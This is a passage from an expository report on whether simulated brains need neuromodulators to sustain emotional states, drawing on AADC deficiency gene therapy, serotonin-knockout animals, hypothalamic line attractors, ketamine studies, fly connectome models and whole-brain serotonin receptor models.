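AADC deficiency depletes more neuromodulators than any other condition described here. The enzyme AADC turns levodopa into dopamine and also performs the last step in making serotonin. Because noradrenaline and adrenaline are made from dopamine, children with the condition are short of all four, as *Gene therapy for neurotransmitter‐related disorders* explains. About 80% of cases are severe. Most of these children can't sit or hold up their heads, and at least 70% of known patients have a moderate to severe physical and intellectual disability.

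Children with AADC deficiency still show emotion. *Gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency by MR-guided direct delivery* (Pearson, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of seven children aged four to nine. Before treatment, all seven had disturbed moods, with frequent crying, irritability or agitation, and the disturbance was severe in three. *Gene therapy in the putamen for curing AADC deficiency and Parkinson's disease* reports that nearly all the children in three earlier trials also showed emotional instability.

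Pearson and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry a working copy of the gene into the midbrain regions that contain the cell bodies of dopamine neurons. They then measured the breakdown products of dopamine and serotonin in the fluid around the brain. The dopamine product rose in every child but stayed below normal. In one child it rose from below 10 to 138 nanomoles per litre after six months, while the normal range starts at 218. The serotonin product stayed very low because the surgeons had not targeted serotonin neurons.

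Three to four weeks after surgery, around the time dopamine production suddenly increased, the children became more irritable and began to make involuntary movements. The movements were worst between one and three months after surgery and eased gradually over the following months. The irritability passed within weeks. All seven children's moods then improved markedly and stayed better. One child died unexpectedly seven months after surgery, and the researchers thought the underlying disease was the most likely cause.

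Since serotonin hadn't recovered, the restored dopamine probably improved the children's moods, but its effect on emotion may have been indirect. Before treatment, every child had several hours a week of oculogyric crises, in which the eyes lock in one direction and the body may go into spasm. These crises stopped completely in six of the seven, and the children slept and fed better, which would make any child cry less. The trial also had no untreated group, and the mood reports came from parents who knew their child had been treated.

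Longer follow-ups provide more evidence about movement than about mood. *Gene Therapy for Dopamine Dyshomeostasis* lists a study that followed 26 children for between one and ten years and found better movement scores in all of them, but those scores don't measure whether a child is happier. *Genetic therapies for movement disorders* reports that serotonin also rose unexpectedly in the first trial, in Taiwan, so that trial's results are harder to attribute to dopamine alone.

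The children's condition before treatment is probably more informative about simulations than their recovery. They had very little dopamine or serotonin and cried often, whereas people often imagine that a brain without neuromodulators would be calm and indifferent. If their crying expressed distress, then a severe shortage of these chemicals leaves negative feelings in place and may make them harder to control. The temporary irritability after surgery suggests that a brain adjusted to very little dopamine may at first react badly to more. Adding dopamine to a simulation late in its development might cause the same reaction.

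### Animals without serotonin in the brain

Researchers can remove serotonin from the brain by deleting the gene for Tph2, the enzyme that starts its production there. *Brain serotonin deficiency affects female aggression* reports that mice without the enzyme are viable, despite the many functions scientists have attributed to serotonin.

Mice that lack serotonin in the brain do not generally look depressed. *Abnormal anxiety- and depression-like behaviors in mice lacking both central serotonergic neurons* describes tests on mice that lacked Tph2 in their serotonin neurons. Mice normally avoid bright or exposed places, and researchers treat a reluctance to enter them as a sign of anxiety. The mice without Tph2 spent more time than normal mice in a lit box and on the open arms of a raised maze. In the usual tests for depression-like behaviour, in which mice are put in water or hung by the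 tail, they gave up struggling no sooner than normal mice.

Rats without Tph2 were also bolder in the maze, and much more aggressive. *Tryptophan Hydroxylase 2 Knockout Male Rats Exhibit a Strengthened Oxytocin System* suggests that they may have been less sensitive to their surroundings and so noticed less difference between the open and closed arms. Such a change in perception or attention could look exactly like reduced fear.

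The same paper contrasts these rats with others that had normal serotonin until a toxin removed 82% of it from part of the prefrontal cortex. The toxin-treated rats became more anxious. The results could differ because the toxin affected only one region, or because rats that never had serotonin developed differently. The difference in oxytocin supports the second explanation, since it shows that at least one other chemical system had changed.

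*Serotonin deficiency induced after brain maturation rescues consequences of early life adversity* describes switching off the gene in adult mice to avoid effects on development. Within four weeks, serotonin had fallen in one of the brain's main sources of it. The loss affected the mice's panic-like escape behaviour and prevented some of the harm from being separated from their mothers as pups. So serotonin still influences emotional behaviour in adults, but having less of it isn't always worse for the animal. This fits the tryptophan studies, in which most healthy volunteers' moods hardly changed.

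### Compensation and combined losses

In these cases, losing a neuromodulator changes some parts of emotion and leaves others recognisable. Rats without dopamine stop seeking food but still react to its taste. Animals without serotonin take more risks and fight more. Probably no single monoamine is necessary for all emotion, at least if emotional behaviour is a reasonable guide to feeling.

A simulation may not do as well, because a brain that grows up without a chemical has years to adjust, perhaps by strengthening other systems or making its receptors more sensitive. Adult rats given the toxin have much less time to adjust, so their normal reactions to sugar are especially good evidence. However, the toxin also removes some wiring, because it kills the dopamine neurons. Zhou and Palmiter's mice have intact wiring, but they lack dopamine from birth and so have time to adjust. Both kinds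 of animal still respond to sweetness, which makes it hard to attribute the result to either lost wiring or gradual adjustment.

The remaining neuromodulators are a more serious problem, because they may be enough to keep a neuron firing. Suppose a neuron's threshold is 14 and each of four chemicals lowers it by 2, so that it is 6 when all four are present. In the simplified formula from the beginning, with a gain of 1 and a summed input of 9, the neuron's output is 3. Removing any one chemical raises the threshold to 8 and cuts the output to 1. Removing two raises it to 10, and the neuron stops firing. Experiments that removed one chemical at a time would show that no single chemical was essential, even though the neuron wouldn't fire with all four removed.

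Real neurons are more complicated, but the example shows why we can't predict the effect of losing all neuromodulators by adding up the effects of losing each one. Children with AADC deficiency come closest to losing them all. They are far more disabled than people who lack only noradrenaline, but they still cry. They also still have acetylcholine, opioids, oxytocin and cortisol, and traces of the chemicals they are short of.

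No person or animal has lived with no neuromodulators at all, and no mammal could. Acetylcholine carries the signal from nerves to the muscles used for breathing, and newborns without cortisol soon become dangerously ill. A simulated brain doesn't have to breathe, so a modeller could keep it running in a chemical state that would kill any mammal.

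## Whether neural wiring alone can sustain an emotional state

A simulated brain without neuromodulators might still startle at a loud noise, since a startle needs only a few fast synapses, but staying frightened is harder. Someone who mistakes a chair in a dark room for a person still has a racing heart and sweaty palms after seeing the mistake. According to Caltech, this persistence distinguishes an emotional state from a reflex. Fellous thought emotions outlast their causes because neuromodulation continues after the trigger is gone. But neurons that excite one another can also keep activity going, and if they can do so for long enough, the wiring might sustain an emotion without neuromodulators.

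### How long a network can hold its activity

The simplest model treats the activity of a group of neurons as a single quantity, x:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx + input

The −x makes the activity die away, and τ is how long this takes in neurons that get no help from their neighbours. A typical value is 20 milliseconds. The wx is recurrent excitation, which the neurons send back to one another. Once the input stops, the activity falls to 37% of its starting value in a time of

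τ / (1 − w)

The feedback strength, w, combines the strength of the synapses with the gain of the neurons. With τ at 20 milliseconds, activity lasts 200 milliseconds when w is 0.9 and 2 seconds when w is 0.99. A neuromodulator that raised the gain by 10% could take w from 0.9 to 0.99 and so make the activity last ten times as long.

If w is exactly 1, the first two terms cancel and the activity stays wherever the last input left it. A second input moves it higher, and it stays there too. In a network of many neurons, this arrangement is called a line attractor. The state of the whole network is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The point can rest anywhere along a particular line, and it returns to the line if pushed off it. Its position along the line can store a quantity, such as how angry an animal is. Neuroscientists call the attractor approximate if the point slowly slides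 back towards one end, as it does when w is slightly below 1.

A slow chemical can sustain a state without feedback. Suppose the neurons release a peptide whose effect on other cells fades with a time constant of 25 seconds. The table compares how much of the neural activity, or of the peptide's effect, remains after the input stops.

| What holds the state | Time constant | Left after 1 second | Left after 10 seconds | Left after 1 minute |
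|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback, w = 0.9 | 200 milliseconds | 0.7% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Fast feedback, w = 0.99 | 2 seconds | 61% | 0.7% | Almost nothing |
| Slow chemical, no feedback | 25 seconds | 96% | 67% | 9% |

Fast feedback could sustain the state for as long as the chemical does if w were 0.9992. But if the synapses became 1% stronger, w would exceed 1 and activity would double about every 1.5 seconds until something stopped it. If they became 1% weaker, the state would last less than 2 seconds. Synapses change strength all the time, so a brain that relied on fast feedback alone would need some way to keep correcting them.

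Feedback through a slow chemical requires much less precise tuning of w. Here τ is the time the chemical's effect takes to fade. With τ at 20 seconds and w at 0.8, the state lasts 100 seconds, and changing w by 1% in either direction changes this by only about 4 seconds.

### Fear after the rat has gone

David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has looked for these mechanisms in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that many neuroscientists thought only controlled reflexes. *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* reports that using light to activate one type of neuron there makes mice defend themselves in several ways. The paper calls the result an emotion state because the behaviour grows with the stimulation, has negative valence, carries over to other situations and persists. These are all criteria for behaviour rather than felt affect.

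Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues, in *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state* (2020), recorded from hypothalamic neurons in mice while holding an anaesthetised rat near each mouse for ten seconds. The neurons stayed active for more than a minute after the rat was removed, with a time constant of about 27 seconds. A toy rat had a weaker and shorter effect.

In another test, the researchers held a caged rat above a mouse in an open arena for 15 seconds. For several minutes afterwards, the mouse kept close to the walls, which is a sign of anxiety. If the researchers silenced the neurons before the rat appeared, the mouse didn't keep to the walls. If they silenced them just after removing the rat, the mouse began to keep to the walls but stopped sooner than usual. The behaviour therefore depended partly on the neurons staying active after the rat was gone. A lingering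 smell can't explain this activity, because a sound like a rat's distress call also kept the neurons active for tens of seconds.

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether the neurons keep one another active by making them produce a toxin that stops them from releasing transmitter. The neurons responded just as strongly to the rat, but their activity faded faster. The toxin may also have stopped them from releasing peptides, so the result shows that signals between cells help sustain the activity, but not which signals. In brain slices, however, the researchers found that the neurons excite one another through glutamate synapses.

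They then tried to reproduce the recordings with computer models. In one model, each neuron received a slow peptide signal and was not connected to the others. Activity faded in all the active neurons together, whereas some of the real neurons peaked only after the rat had gone. Another model used recurrent glutamate synapses with a 200-millisecond time constant. The researchers adjusted its inhibition to get the persistence they wanted, but the pattern of activity still didn't change over time as it did in the mice. The models that worked best combined recurrent connections, fast inhibition and excitation that lasted for seconds.

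The mouse's neurons also continued to distinguish the rat from the sound for tens of seconds. Two models reproduced both this and the changing pattern. One had slow excitation with a time constant of 20 seconds. The other had slow excitation with a time constant of 6 seconds, more connections between nearby neurons, and partly separate inputs for the rat and the sound.

This favours a combination of wiring and slow signalling, but a model can't identify the slow signal. Peptides are good candidates, because the neurons produce dozens of them and have many of the necessary receptors. Kennedy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that involves no neuromodulator. Active neurons release potassium, which support cells called astrocytes may take time to clear.

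Anderson told Caltech that stress hormones do not fully explain lasting fear. A hormone in the blood could keep a mouse anxious, but it is hard to see how it could record whether the mouse had met a rat or only heard one.

### Testing a line attractor with light

A neighbouring part of the ventromedial hypothalamus controls aggression. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found activity there that seemed to track how aggressive a male mouse had become. But recordings alone can't show whether these neurons sustain the state themselves or only reflect activity in another region that does.

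Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by controlling individual neurons with light. The mouse's head must stay still under the microscope, so the mouse can't fight, but watching other mice fight activates many of the same neurons. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor did so both during fighting and while watching.

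After removing the fighting mice, the researchers stimulated five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity in the wider group rose with each pulse and fell only partway back before the next, until it reached a ceiling after the third. The network was adding up the pulses, as a line attractor should. When the researchers stimulated neurons that contributed to a different, faster pattern, the activity moved off the line and soon returned. If they had already moved the activity along the line, it returned to its new position rather than to the starting point. These results are hard to explain if the neurons merely follow another region.

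Stimulating a single neuron also activated others in the group, and about 36% of pairs had a functional connection by the researchers' measure. Across the eight mice, the state lasted longer in those with stronger connections, and connection strength accounted for 87% of the variation in how long it lasted. The wiring, or something that acts through it, therefore affects how long the state lasts.

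However, the activity faded with time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues reproduced this fading in a model with the measured density of connections when the signals between neurons lasted about 20 seconds. A model with only fast glutamate signals, which lasted a tenth of a second, did not reproduce it. The formula above shows why. If τ is 20 seconds, any w between 0.6 and 0.9 gives a time constant in the observed range, but if τ is a tenth of a second, w has to be between 0.998 and 0.9995.

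This is an argument from models, and the experiment didn't measure or block the slow signal. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues later tested the signal's role in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024). They used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for the peptides oxytocin and vasopressin in the neurons that control aggression. The mice attacked less, the persistent activity decreased, and the line attractor disappeared. But overall activity in the neurons fell only slightly, and the neurons still responded differently to males and females and during different behaviours.

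This is probably the best evidence that an emotional state can depend on neuromodulators even when the wiring is in place. The neurons could still respond to another mouse, but the response didn't build up and last as it had before. The researchers edited the genes in adults, so the mice had grown up with the receptors. A simulation that left out the peptides' effects might likewise react to an insult but not stay angry.

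The experiment doesn't show what the peptides contribute. They may carry the slow signal themselves, so that the state lasts as long as their effects do. Or they may raise the neurons' gain, and so w, while some other slow process sustains the state. In that second case, a modeller could leave out the peptides and fix the gain at its usual value, and the simulated mouse would stay angry. Researchers could test this by keeping the receptors active at a constant level and seeing whether the state still built up and faded normally. Either way, because the experiment concerns receptors, it doesn't show how far the peptides travel to reach them.

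Hormones can also determine whether a line attractor exists. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes one in female mice that appears and disappears over the oestrus cycle. When it is present, its activity rises during mating and persists through pauses, which may keep the female aroused until the male resumes. Connectomes from two females a few days apart in the cycle might therefore look much the same even if only one of the animals could sustain this state, although hormones can also change connections.

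A 2025 review by Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, treats the contributions of single neurons, recurrent networks and neuromodulators as open questions. The mechanisms may also differ between species. Most models of working memory rely on recurrent excitation, but a fruit fly preprint by Heintschel, Xu and Grover (2026), *Inhibitory-modulatory coupling generates persistent activity during working memory*, emphasises inhibition and modulation.

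### Eye puffs and ketamine

The best evidence that wiring can sustain an emotional state comes from experiments on people and mice. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) directed brief puffs of air at the eye, as opticians do to test for glaucoma. People blinked at once and then kept their eyes partly closed. Mice did the same. People called the puffs unpleasant. Over a series of eight puffs, the mice closed their eyes more and more, and afterwards they were less interested in seeking a reward.

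Ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses can make people feel detached from themselves, left the first blink intact but reduced the longer eye closure. People on ketamine still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped describing them as unpleasant. Those whose eye closure changed most also reported the greatest change in how the puffs felt. The hypothalamus experiments can't provide this link to people's own descriptions.

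The researchers recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A puff produced a fast signal across much of the brain, followed by a more persistent pattern. Ketamine shortened the persistent pattern in both patients and mice. In the mice, the state that built up over a series of puffs normally took tens of seconds to fade. A simple model reproduced ketamine's effect on this state when the researchers changed only how fast the state decayed. Ketamine's effect was less specific to the persistent pattern in the patients, because it also reduced some of the fast activity in networks involved in emotion and attention.

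The human samples were small. Four volunteers without electrodes took part in a crossover study with ketamine and salt water. They didn't know the order, but all had taken ketamine before and could probably tell the sessions apart, so expectation may have affected their reports. Kauvar and colleagues analysed brain recordings from only seven of the 14 patients with electrodes, choosing those whose longer eye closure had shrunk on ketamine and then recovered. This is a sensible way to study what happens in the brain when the drug works, but it doesn't show how often the drug has this effect.

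Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor whose channels stay open longer than those at the fastest synapses. Phencyclidine (PCP), which blocks the same receptors, had a similar effect in mice. Diazepam and the opioid buprenorphine did not, so general sedation is an unlikely explanation. Kauvar and colleagues also found that ketamine weakened the coupling between the sites with the most persistent activity, as we would expect if recurrent excitation sustained the response. With τ at 200 milliseconds, as in Kennedy and colleagues' model of NMDA receptors, a w of 0.99 makes activity last 20 seconds. If ketamine reduced w by 5%, it would last 3.4 seconds.

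The study therefore supports the idea that fast wiring helps sustain an emotional state, but it doesn't show that wiring can do so alone. The patients and mice had all their neuromodulators throughout. Those chemicals might have kept the gain high enough for recurrent excitation to work, or the excitation might have been needed to keep neurons releasing them. Ketamine can also affect other transmitter systems. Kauvar and colleagues say it is still unknown how the brain sets these timescales.

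In the hypothalamus, persistence depended on peptide receptors, while in the eye-puff study it depended on something that ketamine blocks, most likely NMDA receptors. These results are compatible if a lasting state needs both, as Kennedy and colleagues' models suggest. But the experiments involved different states and largely different brain regions, so irritation after a puff of air may rely more on glutamate than anger does. Nobody has shown that fast synapses alone can sustain an emotional state in a mammal's brain for a minute or more.

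### How quickly the chemicals change

Recordings from awake patients suggest that neuromodulator levels can change within a second, so synapses may not be the only source of the quick part of an emotion.

Bang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Noradrenaline tracks emotional modulation of attention in human amygdala*, used electrodes that surgeons had already implanted to locate the source of patients' seizures. They varied the voltage on an electrode and recorded the resulting current, which depends on the chemicals nearby. After the electrodes were removed, they put them in solutions with known amounts of noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin, and trained a model to recognise each chemical. The results are therefore estimates from a model, although in laboratory tests the model did not confuse noradrenaline with dopamine or serotonin.

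Bang and colleagues repeatedly showed three patients a checkerboard, occasionally replacing it with a photograph. In blocks with highly arousing photographs, noradrenaline in the amygdala rose more after a photograph than after the checkerboard. In blocks with emotional but less arousing photographs, it rose less after a photograph than after the checkerboard, which they say no theory had predicted. With only three patients, this unexpected result may not hold up in a larger group.

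*Emotional words evoke region- and valence-specific patterns of concurrent neuromodulator release* (2025) covers all three chemicals in more people. While patients judged positive, negative and neutral words, researchers recorded from the thalamus in 13 patients and from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion and attention, in six. A word's emotional meaning affected neuromodulator release in both regions, but no chemical simply corresponded to positive or negative words. The pattern depended on the region and, for dopamine in the cingulate, also on the side of the brain.

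These measurements help answer the objection that chemical signalling is too slow for sudden fear. A driver's noradrenaline could change within a second of the lorry swerving, although the reactions this triggers inside the receiving neurons take further time. Those reactions can also outlast the chemical, so a brief release could begin a long mood. A simulation that used only a slowly changing average for each chemical would miss the brief changes, and one that tracked only the concentration would miss the effects that remain after it returns to normal.

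The recordings don't show that the chemicals caused any feeling. Someone can judge "funeral" to be a negative word without becoming sad, and a photograph can attract attention without causing much emotion. To find out whether the chemicals affected feeling, researchers would need to ask patients how they felt and see whether blocking the change in a chemical altered their answers.

### When a lasting state is also a feeling

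Most emotions persist, but so do many states that involve no emotion. People can hold a telephone number in mind for several seconds, and neuroscientists commonly explain this by recurrent excitation. In the eye-puff study, mice also had a persistent response to a neutral tone, though it was shorter than their response to a puff. Ketamine shortened both responses. The drug may therefore make brain activity in general fade faster, including the activity involved in emotion.

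The stimulation experiments also don't show that a mouse feels anything. When Vinograd and colleagues used light to move the activity along the line attractor, the mice showed no obvious change in behaviour. They may have felt aggressive but been able to do little about it with their heads held still, or the activity may only make aggression more likely and produce no feeling until other parts of the brain respond to it. In their 2025 review, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues say only that such states "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans".

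A modeller could make a simulation pass the persistence test quite easily by adding a variable that rises with each insult and fades over a couple of minutes. The simulated person would then behave angrily for a realistic time, but that alone would not show that the person felt angry, just as a changing learning rate does not show that a program is anxious.

The patients' reports are the best reason to connect persistence with feeling, because the unpleasantness and the lasting brain activity both decreased while awareness of the puff remained. But ketamine also makes people feel detached from events, which could reduce the unpleasantness by itself. A more specific drug would give a clearer answer. If people given a drug that blocks oxytocin and vasopressin receptors reported that their anger faded sooner, though an insult stung just as much at first, that would be good evidence that these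 peptides help sustain the feeling as well as the behaviour.

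## What brain simulations omit today and what changes when neuromodulation is added

On the evidence so far, a simulated brain without neuromodulators should react to events but have trouble sustaining or changing a mood. Researchers can partly check this in the fruit fly, whose brain they have simulated neuron by neuron without neuromodulators.

### A fly brain with identical neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 127,400 neurons that are identical except for their connections. The connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair. Software predicts which transmitter each neuron releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

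Let v be the number of millivolts by which a neuron's voltage exceeds its resting level, and let g be the input it is receiving. With time in milliseconds, the model is

20 dv/dt = g − v

5 dg/dt = −g

Whenever a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for each excitatory synapse between the two and falls by 0.275 for each inhibitory one. When v reaches 7, the neuron fires and v returns to 0. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work and fitted only the 0.275.

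Because g fades faster than v can respond, a single jump in g raises v by at most 16% of the jump. A single impulse from one neuron could therefore make a resting neighbour fire only if the first neuron had about 162 excitatory synapses onto the second. Impulses in quick succession add up, so fewer synapses would be enough. If a neuromodulator made the synapses 20% stronger, about 135 would be enough for a single impulse, but the model has no mechanism for making that change.

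The model still predicts feeding behaviour well. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled, this happened in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 95% of the types, though always predicting "no" would have been right about 87%. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% if these 106 are excluded.

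One of the failures probably involved neuromodulation. In living flies, a type of neuron called Usnea is necessary for feeding, but in the model it makes no difference to feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases a neuropeptide. They suppressed a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, and this had the same effect as silencing Usnea. They expect the model to do badly on any circuit with extensive neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses.

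### A virtual fly that is never hungry

Eon Systems, the company where Philip Shiu now works, has connected this brain model to a simulated body. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats.

Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. The brain model doesn't directly control the body's 87 joints. Activity in a few neurons determines, for example, how fast the fly walks or which way it turns, and separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The simulated eyes also send signals to the brain model,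 but these have little effect on what the fly does.

Eon says that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". A real fly's response to sugar depends on how recently it has eaten. Shiu and colleagues found in earlier work that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. In the virtual fly, eating doesn't change the synapses, the neurons' thresholds or how strongly sugar stimulates the sensory neurons, so the fly responds to sugar the same way no matter how much it has eaten.

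A modeller could imitate hunger without simulating any chemicals. In Shiu and colleagues' model, 45 neurons respond when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, and 455 respond when they fire 200 times a second. If the program lowered the sugar-sensing neurons' firing rate as the simulated fly ate, the fly would gradually respond less to food. But hunger is only one of the states that Eon lists. Arousal and readiness to mate also change how a fly responds, and each would need its own adjustments in other circuits.

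The virtual fly has at most a very limited form of wanting, even in the behavioural sense, because it can't want food more at one time than at another. It still looks motivated when it walks up to a piece of banana and eats it.

### The demonstrations of September 2026

Public interest in virtual flies grew after HHMI Janelia, an American research institute, released a connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system. The connectome includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which makes it easier to connect a brain model to a body. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes how people began posting videos of virtual flies playing video games, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Some viewers felt uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly.

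Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The person who made the fly play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said the fly had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. Other projects add a flexible learning program to the connectome, and that program may produce most of the behavior.

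Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) show in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such a combination can be. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of a worm to a simulated fly body, randomly assigning signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, though worms have no legs. All the learning took place outside the connectome, and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the connectome.

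This is a good reason not to infer suffering from a virtual fly's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the simulated brain feels nothing. Someone who thinks the right neural activity is enough for suffering could still worry that the simulated connectome might suffer, whether or not it controls the game.

Even so, little in these models supports the worry. In Shiu and colleagues' model, a bitter taste stops the fly from extending its proboscis, but it doesn't put the fly into a bad state that affects everything else it does. Nothing in the equations takes longer than 20 milliseconds to fade, so a bad state could last only if neurons kept exciting one another, which requires very precise tuning. Without stimulation, no neuron in the model fires. Mineault is probably right about the flies, but he is more certain than the demonstrations justify.

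### Why modellers still leave neuromodulators out

The early plans for brain emulation didn't settle whether an emulation needs neuromodulators. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines an emulation as a model that includes all of a brain's relevant properties, and calls the choice of those properties a crucial issue. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that the 2008 roadmap considers eleven levels of detail, from one equation for a whole population of neurons to a model that tracks individual molecules such as neurotransmitters. An emulation could therefore represent dopamine as separate molecules, as changes in how strongly neurons respond to input, or not at all.

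Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation can tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own random noise. A simulation could therefore get the dopamine concentration slightly wrong, but it couldn't leave dopamine out, since mice without dopamine starve. They also define a "mind emulation" as a model detailed and accurate enough to produce what they call the phenomenological effects of a mind. This definition makes experience part of the goal but doesn't specify which chemicals are necessary for it.

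To copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, engineers would need a detailed database of its parts and rules for how each part changes. That database has been hard to compile for neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues found that most models still omit neuromodulation. They explain that the electron microscopes used to map synapses show little about which receptors or ion channels a neuron has. Recordings of neuromodulators in living brains cover far less than recordings of neural activity, and researchers rarely have both a connectome and activity recordings from the same animal.

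Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting all these kinds of data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers could then add and remove details in models of these small brains to find out which details an emulation needs before they attempt a mammal. This seems sensible, but it would identify only the details that matter for activity and behaviour, and feeling might depend on others.

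### Serotonin receptors in a human brain model

Models of the whole human brain are much coarser than the fly model, which makes it easier to add neuromodulation to them. A modeller needs to know roughly how many receptors each region has, and brain scans can show this. *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects* (Deco, Cruzat and colleagues, 2018) models the effects of LSD this way.

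One simulation divided the brain into 90 regions and represented each by the average activity of a group of excitatory neurons and a group of inhibitory ones. Scans gave the density of the fibres between regions, and an atlas based on scans of 210 people gave the density of serotonin 2A receptors, which LSD activates.

Deco and colleagues wanted to reproduce the brain activity of volunteers who had listened to music after taking LSD or a placebo. They began with the placebo recordings and adjusted a single number, the overall strength of the coupling between regions, until the model matched. They then kept that number fixed and changed the gain of the excitatory neurons. In outline,

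gain in a region = usual gain × (1 + s × receptor density in that region)

Here s is a single number for the whole brain that sets how strongly LSD acts through the receptors. The best value was about 0.2. Suppose that receptor density runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 10 and an input of 12, the simplified neuron from earlier has an output of 2 in a region with no receptors, 3.2 where the density is 0.5, and 4.4 where it is 1. The same drug can therefore more than double the output in one region and leave another unchanged, although each region then also affects its neighbours.

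To judge the match, the researchers compared how the relations between regions changed over time in the model and in the volunteers. They calculated how closely the activity of each pair of regions rose and fell together over 30 successive scans, then repeated the calculation, moving forward two scans each time. They compared each of these patterns with all the others, which gave one distribution of similarities for the volunteers and another for the model. The measure of fit was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At the best value of s, the gap for LSD was about 0.045, so the share of similarities below any chosen value differed by at most about 4.5 percentage points between model and volunteers.

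The fit depended on where the receptors were. When Deco and colleagues randomly reassigned the 90 receptor densities to different regions 200 times, the fit was significantly worse. A map with the same density everywhere fit worst. This supports the earlier conclusion that one brain-wide setting is a poor substitute for serotonin. However, the shuffled maps used the value of s that suited the real map, which gave the real map an advantage.

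Maps of other serotonin receptors also fitted less well than the 2A map. *From neurotransmitters to networks*, a later review, points out that the map of 1A receptors fitted nearly as well. LSD acts on those receptors too, so a model with both might fit better than a model with only one.

Adding the receptor map made the match to the placebo recordings worse, even though natural serotonin activates 2A receptors without LSD. The model may already have included serotonin's average effect, because the researchers had tuned the coupling to people whose serotonin was working normally. A model without any neuromodulators can therefore match an ordinary brain quite well but be unable to respond when the brain's chemistry changes.

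The main advantage of such a model is that researchers can change it in ways they can't change a person, such as by moving the receptors. *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics* recommends whole-brain models for this reason, since scans show only correlations between receptors and brain activity. Researchers have also used these models to identify regions where stimulation might switch a brain from sleep to wakefulness.

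*Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* describes a model that used gene activity across the cortex to estimate where LSD would raise the gain. The model reproduced the main pattern of changes in volunteers' brains. When fitted to each volunteer separately, it also captured differences in brain response that were related to how altered the volunteer's consciousness was. The model can therefore help explain why one person's brain responds more strongly than another's, but only the volunteers had the experiences.

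### Serotonin that responds to the brain

In Deco and colleagues' model, the modeller sets s and the neurons respond, but nothing the neurons do affects serotonin. In a living brain, neural activity also controls how much serotonin the raphe nuclei release. Kringelbach, Cruzat, Cabral and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems*, added this second direction and applied the model to psilocybin, another drug that activates 2A receptors. In outline,

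change in serotonin = release by the raphe nuclei − uptake

change in neural activity = signals from other regions + (receptor density × effect of serotonin) − decay

The two equations form a loop, because the release of serotonin depends on neural activity.

A feedback loop between neural activity and serotonin could matter for emotion because it can amplify a response. Suppose one unit of extra neural activity releases enough serotonin to add another half unit. That half adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If the modeller fixes serotonin at its usual level, the total stays at one. Because chemical effects can fade slowly, the extra activity might also outlast its trigger. However, real serotonin often reduces activity, and a loop with that effect would weaken a response.

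Kringelbach and colleagues conclude that two-way coupling is essential for understanding how a brain with fixed anatomy can be so flexible, but their evidence supports only the claim that it helps to explain brain scans of people on psilocybin. Another model might produce the same flexibility without it. The fly models do show the problem these researchers want to solve, since a simulated fly with a fixed connectome and fixed settings never gets hungry or full.

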